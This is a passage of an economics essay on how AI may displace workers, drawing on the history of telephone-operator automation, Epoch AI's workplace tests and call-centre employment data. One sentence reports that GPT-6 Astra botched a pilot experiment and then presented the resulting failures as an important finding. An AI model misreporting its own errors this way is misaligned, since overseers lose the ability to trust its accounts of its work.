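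This was possible because customers wanted more bank branches when branches became cheaper, and each branch still needed some people. Telephone operators were in a similar position for a time, because demand for calls grew and long-distance calls still needed operators. The number of operators nationally therefore rose until about 1950, even though cutovers removed about a third of the operators in the towns that converted.

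The growth in tellers did not last either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in 2008 and roughly 350,000 in 2023. Online banking is a likely cause. Price reports that by 2003 about 90% of banks with deposits of more than $300 million offered it, compared with about 10% of those with less than $25 million. Cash machines had replaced one of the teller's tasks, but online banking let customers do others without visiting a branch. Similarly, operators lost most of their remaining work when customers began to dial their own long-distance calls.

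Bessen also compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with those that existed in 2010. Most had survived. Some had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, or because a different technology had replaced it, as happened to telegraph operators. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, mainly to automation. Push-button elevators had existed since around 1900, so this change was slow too. As with the telephone, users took over the main task themselves, in this case by pressing a button.

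This finding is good evidence that automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation, but we can infer little from it about how many jobs remain. Bessen's comparison includes telephone operators among the surviving occupations, although the number of operators fell by roughly 95% between 1950 and 2011.

### How the examples were chosen

People who write about slow technologies choose slow examples, and a technology that everyone adopted within five years attracts fewer studies because it leaves less to explain. Webb brought up the telephone while explaining how long major technologies take. Manuelli and Seshadri studied the tractor because its slow adoption was well known and other economists had struggled to explain it. David and Wright studied factory electrification partly to understand why computers had done so little for productivity.

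Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because it had money, skilled managers, its own factory and full knowledge of the machine, so they could rule out several common explanations for delay. That makes the case useful for finding causes, but the length of the delay may not be typical.

The larger collections have the opposite bias, because they mostly contain successes. All twelve of Mansfield's innovations eventually reached every large firm he studied, and Stokey notes that many innovations have no data on their spread. Connolly and McTighe's "girlless" telephone system, patented in 1879, is unlikely to appear in such a collection. The Bell System's delay would be 99 years if it were counted from that patent instead of from Strowger's invention.

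The range of 15 to 30 years is therefore a better guide than any single famous case to how fast a successful technology spreads after a tenth of its eventual users have adopted it. Forecasters cannot use it to predict how long a new invention will take to reach that first tenth, or whether it ever will.

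## Which causes of the delay apply to AI?

People who forecast AI's effect on jobs often cite telephone operators, usually to argue that machines replace workers slowly. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the Bell System was slow to automate. Some of its obstacles were specific to telephone exchanges, and AI faces others that Bell did not.

### How forecasters use the telephone

Michael Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues in 2023 that a single company took 90 years after the invention of full automation to adopt it completely. He gave two reasons, both of which fit the history. Bell had built much of its other work around the operators, and converting an exchange had a large fixed cost. But Strowger's machine was far from full automation, and the number of operators kept growing until about 1950, whereas Webb put the peak in 1920.

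Webb listed ways in which language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could spread faster than earlier technologies and ways in which they could be just as slow, but he did not predict that AI would take 90 years. *What the past can tell us about how AI will affect jobs*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter based on the interview, says it took 90 years for the last manual operator to lose her job. It infers that AI may need many decades to replace workers, though it adds that AI might be different. The last operator is a poor guide to the others, since half of Bell's telephones had dials about 17 years after the first cutover.

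Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws on Feigenbaum and Gross. He advises forecasters to ask how AI connects with a company's other work and where those connections could block it. The advice is sensible, but his dates for the telephone changeover are too late. He writes that it began in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s, but 60% of Bell's telephones already had dials in 1940. He ends it in 1991, when Kerman, California, replaced its switchboard, although Kerman's customers had been dialling most of their own calls for years. These dates make Bell's delay in adopting the machine look forty years longer than it was.

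In March 2026, for the telephone's 150th anniversary, the news site Semafor forecast that AI would displace workers more slowly than people expect. It argued that phasing out operators took at least six decades even though the technology was "more than capable of doing the operator's job" all along.

Semafor's statement is wrong for the first quarter of a century and fair only for local calls after that. The design used at La Porte could not have served a city, and Bell's engineers did not judge automatic switching equal to operators until about 1917. Even then, it could handle only local calls. Most of Bell's telephones had dials by 1950, so many of that year's 342,000 operators must have been doing work that no machine could yet do.

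Bell's managers valued human qualities such as service and flexibility, according to Price's history for the Richmond Fed. This preference probably accounts for only a few years of the delay, because the managers approved the machines within two years of their engineers' recommendation. Semafor, which used Price's history as its source, nonetheless credits the operators' survival to those qualities.

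Semafor also predicts that today's workers "will mostly hang on to their jobs" and that their children will not. The pattern for telephone operators was closer to the reverse, since women over 25 who were working as operators when their town converted to automatic switching lost the most, while girls who would have become operators mostly found other work.

Other writers use the same history as a warning. *Kvinnodominerande yrken kan förlora fler jobb till AI* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article based on a CNBC report, cites the telephone exchanges as a technology that eliminated women's jobs. It reports that almost one woman in ten in high-income countries works in an occupation at particularly high risk of being affected by AI. Both uses are legitimate, because the change happened slowly across the country but suddenly in each town.

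### The argument for a slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the use of those products in everyday work. They argue that the last stage will take decades however fast the methods improve, because people, companies and institutions change their habits slowly. They expect it to take longest where mistakes are dangerous.

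Feigenbaum and Gross think the history of the telephone illustrates some of today's automation problems. Companies adopted AI quickly for narrow jobs such as recommending products, and more slowly for complicated ones such as drug discovery, where each step affects many others.

Webb added three reasons why companies might hold back even when the technology works:

- **Liability.** A company cannot excuse a death or a missing payment by blaming the AI. If a model makes a serious mistake once in a thousand cases, a large company will certainly see that mistake happen, and it may end up in the news.
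- **Organised opposition.** Doctors and lawyers have powerful professional bodies that help decide who may do their work.
- **Waiting.** A company that expects better AI next year, and must pay to install any version, may do best to let others go first and learn from their mistakes.

### The argument for a fast change

Semafor quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who told The Atlantic that he was "super worried" about major job losses in the United States as early as 2026. He was worried because people at the AI companies seemed to him as frightened as he was. Their fear is evidence of what insiders believe, but it does not explain how companies would replace workers so quickly.

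Webb explains more of the mechanism in the interview. A language model can do many kinds of work from the day it is released, whereas the first personal computers did little until somebody wrote programs for them. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979, persuaded many people to buy one. The developer of a language model pays for training once, and customers share the result, with no need for new buildings and little need for new equipment.

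AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, unlike Strowger's switch, which could not print directories or teach people to dial. Webb gives the example of an Australian bank that spent more than a billion dollars replacing old computer systems. Such projects are difficult largely because of old programs written in languages that few people still know, such as COBOL. GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, could already read and translate them.

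### Performance parity

Bell waited longest for a machine as good as its operators, and AI users also have to wait for AI as good as the workers it would replace. But AI is improving much faster than telephone switching machines did, and it matches people at different tasks at different times.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested this on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models' output on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research against the standards they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

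Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis.

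In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

If the tasks and the marking stayed the same, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. Bell's engineers needed 14 years to get from their unsuccessful 1903 system to parity. The remaining 18 points may be much harder to gain, since Hong and colleagues warn that a model can score well by meeting the easier requirements. Still, their test does not support a forecast that parity in office work is decades away.

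Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

Mollick (2026), who teaches at the Wharton business school, reached a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He considers it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, with gaps that are getting harder to describe. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

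Parity also keeps getting harder to reach, because workers who use AI are getting faster, as operators did with better switchboards. A company deciding whether to replace a worker with a model should compare the model alone with the worker using it, which is a higher standard than the one in Epoch's test.

### Redesigning the company

Bell had to change its telephones, numbers, directories and bills because the machine could not take an operator's place at the switchboard, whereas a language model can often take a worker's place at the computer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software by working on the screen. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

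AI that can work with software designed for people reduces β, the value of matching technologies in Feigenbaum and Gross's model, since the neighbouring tasks can stay as they are. The earlier example, with two activities and a large market, shows how much this could matter:

| | β = 0.15 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, all manual | 10.89 | 9.61 |
| Operating profit, only the central task automated | 10.24 | 10.24 |
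| Change in profit before paying for the machine | −0.65 | +0.63 |
| Change in profit after paying 0.5 for the machine | −1.15 | +0.13 |

With the lower β, automating a single task pays for itself. Automating everything still brings the largest gain, but the company can get there one step at a time without losing money on the first step. (The figures remain illustrative, and nobody has measured β for AI.)

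Redesign still matters for the larger savings. A company that gives each employee an AI assistant and changes nothing else is much like Bell in its Newark trial, where operators still took every number. Webb repeats the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that watchmakers did not create the digital watch by replacing each cog with a digital cog. Webb imagines a chief executive who could query every customer call and sales record directly, without waiting for layers of managers to summarise them. A company that worked like that would need fewer managers, so its managers may be slow to support the change.

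Feigenbaum and Gross point out another difference that could slow the adoption of AI. Bell could afford to install machines that cost more at first because it expected to learn, over many years, how to use them profitably. A company in a fast-changing market may not be able to wait that long.

The need for redesign is a weaker obstacle to the first uses of AI than it was to the first dial exchanges, but it is still a strong obstacle to replacing whole departments.

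### Fixed cost and small users

Bell automated small towns last. That cause of delay mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a one-person business can start using a language model on the same day as a bank, for the price of a subscription.

The fixed cost does not vanish when a company wants the model to do a whole task reliably, because it has to connect the model to its records, test it and decide who checks the results. Suppose that an employee handles a case for $10, and a model handles it for $2, including the checking. (These figures are invented.)

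1. If connecting and testing the model costs $50,000, the company breaks even after 50,000 / (10 − 2) = 6,250 cases.
2. If a ready-made product costs $400 to set up, the company breaks even after 50 cases.
3. If the model and the checking together cost $11 a case, no number of cases is enough.

The third situation hardly arose for Bell, because its machines cost a great deal to install but very little per call. For users of AI, the cost per case can be the main obstacle. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, built its test around fields where the strongest models are worth their price, such as chip design, law and finance. It left out government and real estate.

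Prices for a given quality of work are falling. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. In 2023 Webb worried that a few suppliers would keep prices high, as monopolies do, but cheaper alternatives now follow the leaders fairly closely. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download score about the same as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

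The order of adoption may differ from Bell's. Large companies have the most to save, but they also have the most complicated old software and the most to lose from a public mistake. Small companies can move first, as some independent telephone companies did in the 1890s. At companies of any size, the last tasks to be automated will probably be those that are rare, have never been written down, or have to be done in person.

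Old equipment also delays AI less than it delayed automatic telephone switching. A company can start using AI for office work without waiting for something like a switchboard to wear out, though it may have old software that is costly to replace.

### Regulation and liability

The history of the telephone does not support forecasts that regulation will slow AI. Price regulation probably sped up Bell's replacement of operators with machines, if it had any effect, and most companies that might use AI are not subject to it.

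The rules that could slow AI are mainly about who may do a job and who is liable for mistakes. Operators needed no licence, and their union lost its strike in 1923. Webb's research found that AI could do the most in well-paid jobs, peaking at about the 88th percentile of pay. Some of the people in those jobs are much better organised than the operators were. He says doctors kept video consultations out of ordinary practice for years, until the pandemic left no alternative. He also expects a fight over whether a language model may prescribe medicine, however skilled it is.

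Mistakes also do more harm in these professions. A wrong prescription can kill a patient, while a call misdirected by an automatic exchange only reached a wrong number. A hospital therefore has good reason to demand far more evidence than Bell's engineers collected before 1917.

Governments can quickly restrict AI or lift restrictions. Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023 and soon allowed it again. Regulation is therefore a new cause of delay in medicine and law, and forecasters can't use the history of the telephone to estimate it. It is a much weaker cause of delay for the many office jobs that need no licence.

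### What customers and workers will accept

Bell had to send people to customers' homes to teach them to dial. People need less training to use AI because they can give it instructions in ordinary language, although they still have to learn when to trust the answers.

A preference for dealing with a person could protect more jobs now than it did then. Telephone customers, like those in Bryant Pond, had to accept dials because they usually had no other phone company to choose. A customer who dislikes a shop's AI can often go to another shop. Semafor's writer still asks her human boss about a sensitive client, even though Claude can offer advice. But the preference protects jobs only as long as customers will pay more for a person. Most telephone customers gave up their operators without much of a struggle.

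Unlike telephone operators with the dial, many workers can also decide how much to use AI. Webb gives the example of teachers, who control what happens in their classrooms and often ignore what governments want. A teacher who has spent years preparing lessons has little reason to abandon them for software that seems worse at first.

### What has happened so far

Businesses were still early in adopting AI in 2025. US Census Bureau surveys found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025.

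Two studies from 2025 looked for AI's effects on employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. They found no effect of AI chatbots on workers' earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

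The American result resembles what happened when telephone companies stopped hiring beginners and let experienced operators stay, though other changes in the economy may explain part of it. Both studies are good evidence that the first two or three years of a new technology can pass without mass unemployment. But they cover models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor evidence about the next few years.

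Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effects have been smaller than the test scores might imply because a model that does 65% of what an employee should do still leaves somebody to find and fix the mistakes. They expect companies to hand over more tasks as models meet the full standard on them, and the effects to grow. If they are right, several years of small effects could come before a much faster change.

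### Two forecasts that failed

Rose Sullivan told the Temporary National Economic Committee of Congress in 1940 that full mechanisation was a few years off, but Bell did not finish converting local service until 1978. Her mistake is understandable, since Bell had gone from almost no dial telephones to 60% in about twenty years. But the remaining exchanges were the ones where conversion saved the least. Even without the war, Bell would have reached only about 73% by 1945 if it had followed the logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures.

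Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, whom Conversable Economist quotes, made the opposite mistake in 1964. She thought the operators' decline might be nearly over because there were several kinds of call that no foreseeable machine could completely handle. She was partly right about the machines, since operators in Kerman still connected credit-card calls in 1991, but most operators' jobs were gone by 1984.

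An employer does not need a model that meets Epoch's standard to manage with fewer people. No model met that standard on any task, but anyone who finds this reassuring is making the same mistake as Baker, who assumed that an operator's job was safe until a machine could do all of it.

Her contemporaries were no better at predicting how soon computers would replace workers. Webb recalls that in 1963 the US Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, warned that automation would soon throw workers onto a "human slag heap". According to Webb, computers did take over much of the work people had in mind, but it took about 50 years.

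Sullivan and Wirtz saw a real trend and assumed that the difficult cases would follow as quickly as the easy ones, while Baker assumed that the difficult cases would stay difficult. Forecasters can make either mistake about AI. Enthusiasts, encouraged by the recent speed of progress, are tempted to make the first, and people whose work the models still do badly are tempted to make the second.

### Four dates to estimate

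A forecaster can make better use of the telephone case by estimating four dates for each task, because each date was determined by different causes. The last column gives rough estimates for computer-based office work where mistakes are not dangerous. These are judgements based on the comparison above, and other people could reasonably choose different dates.

| Date | Bell System | Main causes for Bell | Rough estimate for AI |
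|---|---|---|---|
| Performance parity | 28 years after the invention | Quality of the machine, complexity of city networks | Already reached for a few tasks, one to five years away for many others |
| First adoption | 2 years after parity | Preparing the exchange | From a few weeks to a year after parity |
| Half adoption | About 17 years after first adoption | Savings at each exchange, the Depression | 3 to 10 years after first adoption |
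| Last holdout | 59 years after first adoption | Tiny savings in small places | Decades, if ever |

The date of an invention is almost useless for predicting when it will reach parity with human workers. A machine existed in 1889, but nobody could have deduced from that date that parity would come in 1917. AI forecasters can measure parity directly by giving models real work and marking it as strictly as they would an employee's. They should repeat the test often, since a result could be out of date within a month.

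First adoption can come very soon after parity when a task needs little preparation. Epoch was already using AI for its basic charts when it published its first results. A hospital or a bank might need years of tests and approvals, and the two years Bell took are weak evidence of how long those would take.

Half adoption matters most for forecasts of jobs, and it is the hardest to estimate. The Census Bureau's figures allow the same calculation as Bell's:

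1. For autumn 2023, ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.18.
2. For August 2025, ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20.
3. The rise is 0.98 in about 1.9 years, or 0.52 a year, compared with 0.116 a year for Bell.
4. The share would reach one half 2.20 / 0.52 = 4.2 years after August 2025, or in late 2029.

Two points near the bottom of an adoption curve are a weak basis for a forecast. The survey also counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI for very little of its work, so half of firms could be using AI years before it does half of any particular task. Three years seems a reasonable lower limit for half adoption of a task, and ten years allows for slow redesign and cautious large companies.

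Adding the estimates gives a range for a task that models cannot yet do well enough. If models reach parity in one year, adoption starts immediately and the halfway point comes three years later, AI would do half of the work by the end of 2030. If parity takes five years, adoption starts a year after that and the halfway point takes another ten years, it would do so in 2042. Simply counting 90 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would give 2112.

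The last holdout should have almost no weight in a forecast about employment, because few jobs are left by then.

The number of jobs can't be worked out from the four dates alone, because it also depends on how much of the work people want. The number of telephone operators kept rising for decades while the dial spread. If AI cuts the labour in each unit of work by 40%, employment holds steady only if people buy 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as much of the work. The effect on jobs can differ between employers. In Webb's two examples, a company whose salespeople suddenly sell five times as much would probably keep them all, while a care home that makes its nurses twice as productive might decide to employ half as many.

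## How far has AI replaced call-centre workers?

AI now answers many routine customer enquiries, but by mid-2026 the number of call-centre workers worldwide was only about 5% below its peak. The decline was getting steeper. Call-centre work is the closest job today to the telephone operator's. Agents wear headsets and deal with one caller after another, and in many countries most of them are women.

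### What agents do and what AI does

Customer service representatives answer questions, process orders and handle complaints, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the United States they typically need a high-school diploma and learn the work on the job. Half of them earned less than $21.53 an hour in May 2025. The official category also covers workers outside call centres, because nearly every industry employs these representatives.

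Some AI systems help the agent, for example by suggesting replies. Fortune (2026) cites a 2023 study, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, of more than 5,000 support agents who became more productive with an AI assistant. Such help can also reduce the number of jobs, since fewer agents can then serve the same number of customers.

Other systems talk to the customer in the agent's place, and several companies have announced large savings from them:

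- Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats. It put this at the work of 700 agents.
- Salesforce, a software company, cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, credited AI agents.
- Sky, a British broadcaster, cut 2,000 contact-centre jobs in a restructuring led by AI, according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*.

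These figures are weak evidence of how many problems AI solves. A chat handled by AI may end with the customer giving up, and a company can cut staff by making people wait longer. Salesforce also sells AI agents to other companies, so it gains from saying they work.

### Is employment falling?

The most pessimistic and most optimistic accounts of call-centre employment in 2026 use different workers, countries and dates.

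| Source | Who it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | December 2023 to mid-2026 | −5.3% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US customer service representatives | 2023 to 2025 | −4% to −7% |
| Philippine industry association | Outsourcing workers in the Philippines | 2016 to 2025 | Nearly doubled, to 2 million |

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, compares each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Headcount fell in only the latest eight of the 70 comparisons, and the most recent fall was the largest. Revelio sells workforce data compiled largely from online professional profiles, so its figures may miss workers without one.

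Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, quotes official US counts of 2,859,000 representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 in the latest figures it had, a fall of about 4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives 2,666,000 for 2025, about 7% below the 2023 count. The Bureau publishes more than one series for each occupation, so the larger fall may partly come from comparing different series.

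Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gives the optimistic account. Rogelberg reports Slok's figures in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. They come from the IT & Business Process Association of the Philippines and show employment rising every year from 2016 to 2025. The association also represents companies that do IT and other office work, so its total probably includes many people who never take a call.

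Slok has no count of call-centre workers for India and uses the national unemployment rate instead, which fell from around 7% in 2021 to 6% in July 2026. This is poor evidence about call centres because the rate covers the whole workforce, and 2021 was a pandemic year from which most economies recovered.

Both accounts can be right. Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries, so the Philippines could have kept growing while the world total fell. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, also found that job growth in industries exposed to AI, including call centres, has slowed most since late 2022 in three rich countries, Germany, Australia and the United States, according to the Korean news report *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026). The Philippine figures also stop in 2025, before the steepest part of the decline Revelio found.

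Slok attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes each customer contact cheaper, companies may serve more customers and need more agents. That could be happening in the Philippines, where agents cost much less than in America, but it has not happened in the world as a whole since 2023.

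Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 275 leaders of customer service departments. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% had reduced their number of agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If the other departments had stayed the same size, the average cut would be 0.21 × 16.7% = 3.5% over 18 months, or a little over 2% a year. That is close to the roughly 2% a year implied by Revelio's figures. But the survey counts large and small departments equally, and it leaves out cuts that managers did not attribute to AI.

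The share of departments that had cut staff barely changed in a year. In a similar survey in October 2025, 20% had cut staff, while 55% said they were handling more customers with the same number of staff (Gartner, 2025).

Some cuts may not appear in such surveys. In *Call center e IA, il primo settore che l'algoritmo svuota*, Cavalli (2026) reports that an anonymous worker in the Philippines said half their department had gone and the company had recorded the cuts as ordinary redundancies. One worker's account cannot show how common this is.

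### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Revelio's best evidence is a comparison with other office and administrative jobs in middle-income countries. Call-centre employment moved in step with those jobs until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while the other jobs have kept growing. A general slump would have affected both, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes that affected mainly call centres, such as better websites and apps.

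The most detailed study of AI and employment covers many occupations, including customer service. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated the American payroll study that found a 13% relative fall in young workers' employment in 2025. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that were in the data throughout. The calculation has three steps:

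1. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.
2. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.
3. Dividing one by the other gives 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace.

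The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same method. The earlier 13% figure was also adjusted for changes at each firm. Older workers still had no comparable gap. Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the losses were largest in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Critics have raised four main problems:

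- **Earlier trends.** Jobs exposed to AI boomed in the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. The study's reply is that they had returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points below it.
- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and something else may have hurt young graduates. Adjusting for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 points to 9.
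- **Interest rates.** Rates rose sharply in 2022, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the three economists answer that this does not explain why young workers suffered most. Adjusting for it barely changes their estimate.
- **The sample.** ADP's customers in the study are larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large official survey, although the two agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

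Studies using public data have had mixed results. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a national survey that young people in exposed jobs had done worse than other groups, though their number had hardly changed. A 2025 study by Chandar, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), used the same kind of survey and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

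The education result is the most serious of these objections, but it may exaggerate the problem. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. AI is probably one cause of the fall in young workers' hiring, but the study cannot show how many call-centre jobs AI removed, because the 19% figure covers customer support together with software development and many other occupations.

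### Why companies still employ people

People now handle the cases that machines cannot finish. The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) describes a bank agent in South Korea, where call centres began passing routine enquiries to AI about three years ago. Many customers reach her after a long time with the automated system, and some are shouting. She estimates that customers show irritation about three times as often as before. They are also reluctant to hang up because they fear they will not reach a person again.

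One bank call-centre agent has begun to get calls from customers' AI assistants. She received about one a week at first, and two or three a day within two weeks. The bank requires customers to confirm their identity themselves for sensitive transactions, so when an assistant says its user is too busy to talk, she sometimes has to telephone the user. AI is therefore creating some work for agents as well as removing it.

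In a survey by the research institute of a Korean trade union federation, 60.8% of call-centre workers said their conditions had got worse since digital technology, including AI, arrived. The federation has a stake in such a finding, but the result is consistent with what the agent describes.

Some companies cut too far. Klarna's chief executive admitted he had pushed cost-cutting too hard, and the company started hiring people again, according to Cavalli. In the survey that Gibson reports, 7% of service leaders had rehired staff after earlier cuts and another 11% planned to.

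Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, citing mainly the limits of the technology (Gartner, 2026). This is plausible, since the 7% that have already rehired equal a third of the 21% that cut staff. But a company that dismisses a hundred agents and rehires ten counts as having rehired. The prediction also came before the strongest models of late 2026, and Gartner earns money by advising companies on these decisions.

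### The right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 bans companies from offering only automated customer service (BOE, 2025). A customer who telephones or writes online can ask for a person at any point, and chatbots must offer that choice from the main menu. The person must answer in real time, and companies must meet 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor.

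The law covers companies of any size that supply water, energy, passenger transport or post, and other companies with more than 250 employees, €50 million in sales or €43 million in assets. It applies wherever the call centre is, so a Spanish company cannot avoid it by moving the work abroad. Banks and telecommunications companies follow their own sector's rules first, and the law adds a similar ban on automated-only service to the rules for banks.

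The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave companies until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Monlex (2026), a briefing for employers. It is therefore too early to measure its effect on jobs.

The law will probably protect fewer jobs than it seems to. It sets no minimum number of agents and allows an AI system to answer first. A company needs only enough people to serve the customers who ask for one, so the law will protect fewer jobs if customers become satisfied with the AI. In the meantime, the three-minute rule makes it harder for companies to use long queues to discourage customers from asking for a person.

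Italy has a narrower rule. Its communications regulator requires telecommunications companies to let customers reach a person by telephone, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the requirement. Call-centre workers held a national strike on 11 November 2026, and their unions estimated that 2,000 of the 4,000 jobs in Piedmont were at risk.

### Agents and operators compared

| | Telephone operators | Call-centre agents |
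|---|---|---|
| First work to go | Local calls | Routine enquiries |
| Work left to people | Long-distance calls, callers in difficulty | Complaints, identity checks, cases the AI could not solve |
| Staff who leave in a year | Up to 40% | 30 to 45% in the US |
| Size of the cut | About 36% when a town converted | 16.7% over 18 months, at companies that cut because of AI |
| Total employment | Rose for about 30 years after Bell's first cutover | Began to fall about a year after ChatGPT appeared |

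Turnover absorbs much of the cut in both cases. If 30% of agents leave each year and the company replaces none of them, 41% will have gone after 18 months (1 − 0.7^1.5). The average cut of 16.7% is far smaller, so most companies could make it without dismissing anyone. In Gibson's report, 45% of service leaders had frozen hiring, while only 20% had used forced reductions. According to a Gartner release from April 2026, 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually as people left. That is three times the share who told Gartner they had cut staff because of AI, so the smaller share may understate how common cuts are.

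As with the operators, a hiring freeze shifts the loss to people who would have taken the job next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects about 289,500 openings a year for US customer service representatives, almost entirely to replace people who leave. Young workers will probably notice first, because fewer of those openings will be available to them.

Agents who leave do not often move up. Revelio found that only 10.8% of those who changed jobs in middle-income countries went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures include people who left by choice, so they do not measure the effect of losing a job to AI.

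Bell automated its telephone exchanges town by town, whereas call centres everywhere gained access to similar language models within months of each other. Displaced agents therefore have fewer workplaces that haven't changed to move to than the operators had.

Replacing call-centre workers with AI is also easier to do gradually and to reverse than a cutover was. A company can give AI one kind of enquiry, watch the results, and hire people again if customers complain, as Klarna did. This makes a single large shock less likely in any one workplace, but it also makes AI less risky to try, so more companies may try it sooner.

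### Forecasts and who makes them

| Forecast | Who made it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support jobs "totally gone" | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Sells AI |
| Half of call-centre workers could lose their jobs by 2030 | Forrester | Sells research on the subject |
| AI will solve 80% of common customer problems alone by 2029 | Gartner | Sells advice on the subject |
| AI could cut support costs by 25 to 50% | Chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company | Needs to persuade clients and investors |
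| 5.3% fewer US representatives in 2035 than in 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | None obvious |

Sellers's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) contrasts Altman's remark with the continued growth in the Philippines. Bloomberg publicised Forrester's forecast in an article that Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026) summarises.

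The official American forecast looks too slow, as it implies a loss of about half a per cent a year, while the occupation shrank by 4 to 7% between 2023 and 2025. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that advertisements for customer service jobs are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, though advertisements for all jobs are above it. Forrester has a product to sell, but these numbers come from the job site Indeed.

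For Forrester's forecast to come true, call-centre employment would have to fall by about 14% a year from mid-2026, halving by the end of 2030. That is roughly six or seven times the rate that Revelio measured. But if 30% of agents leave each year, companies could reach that rate without dismissing anyone, by replacing only about half of those who leave.
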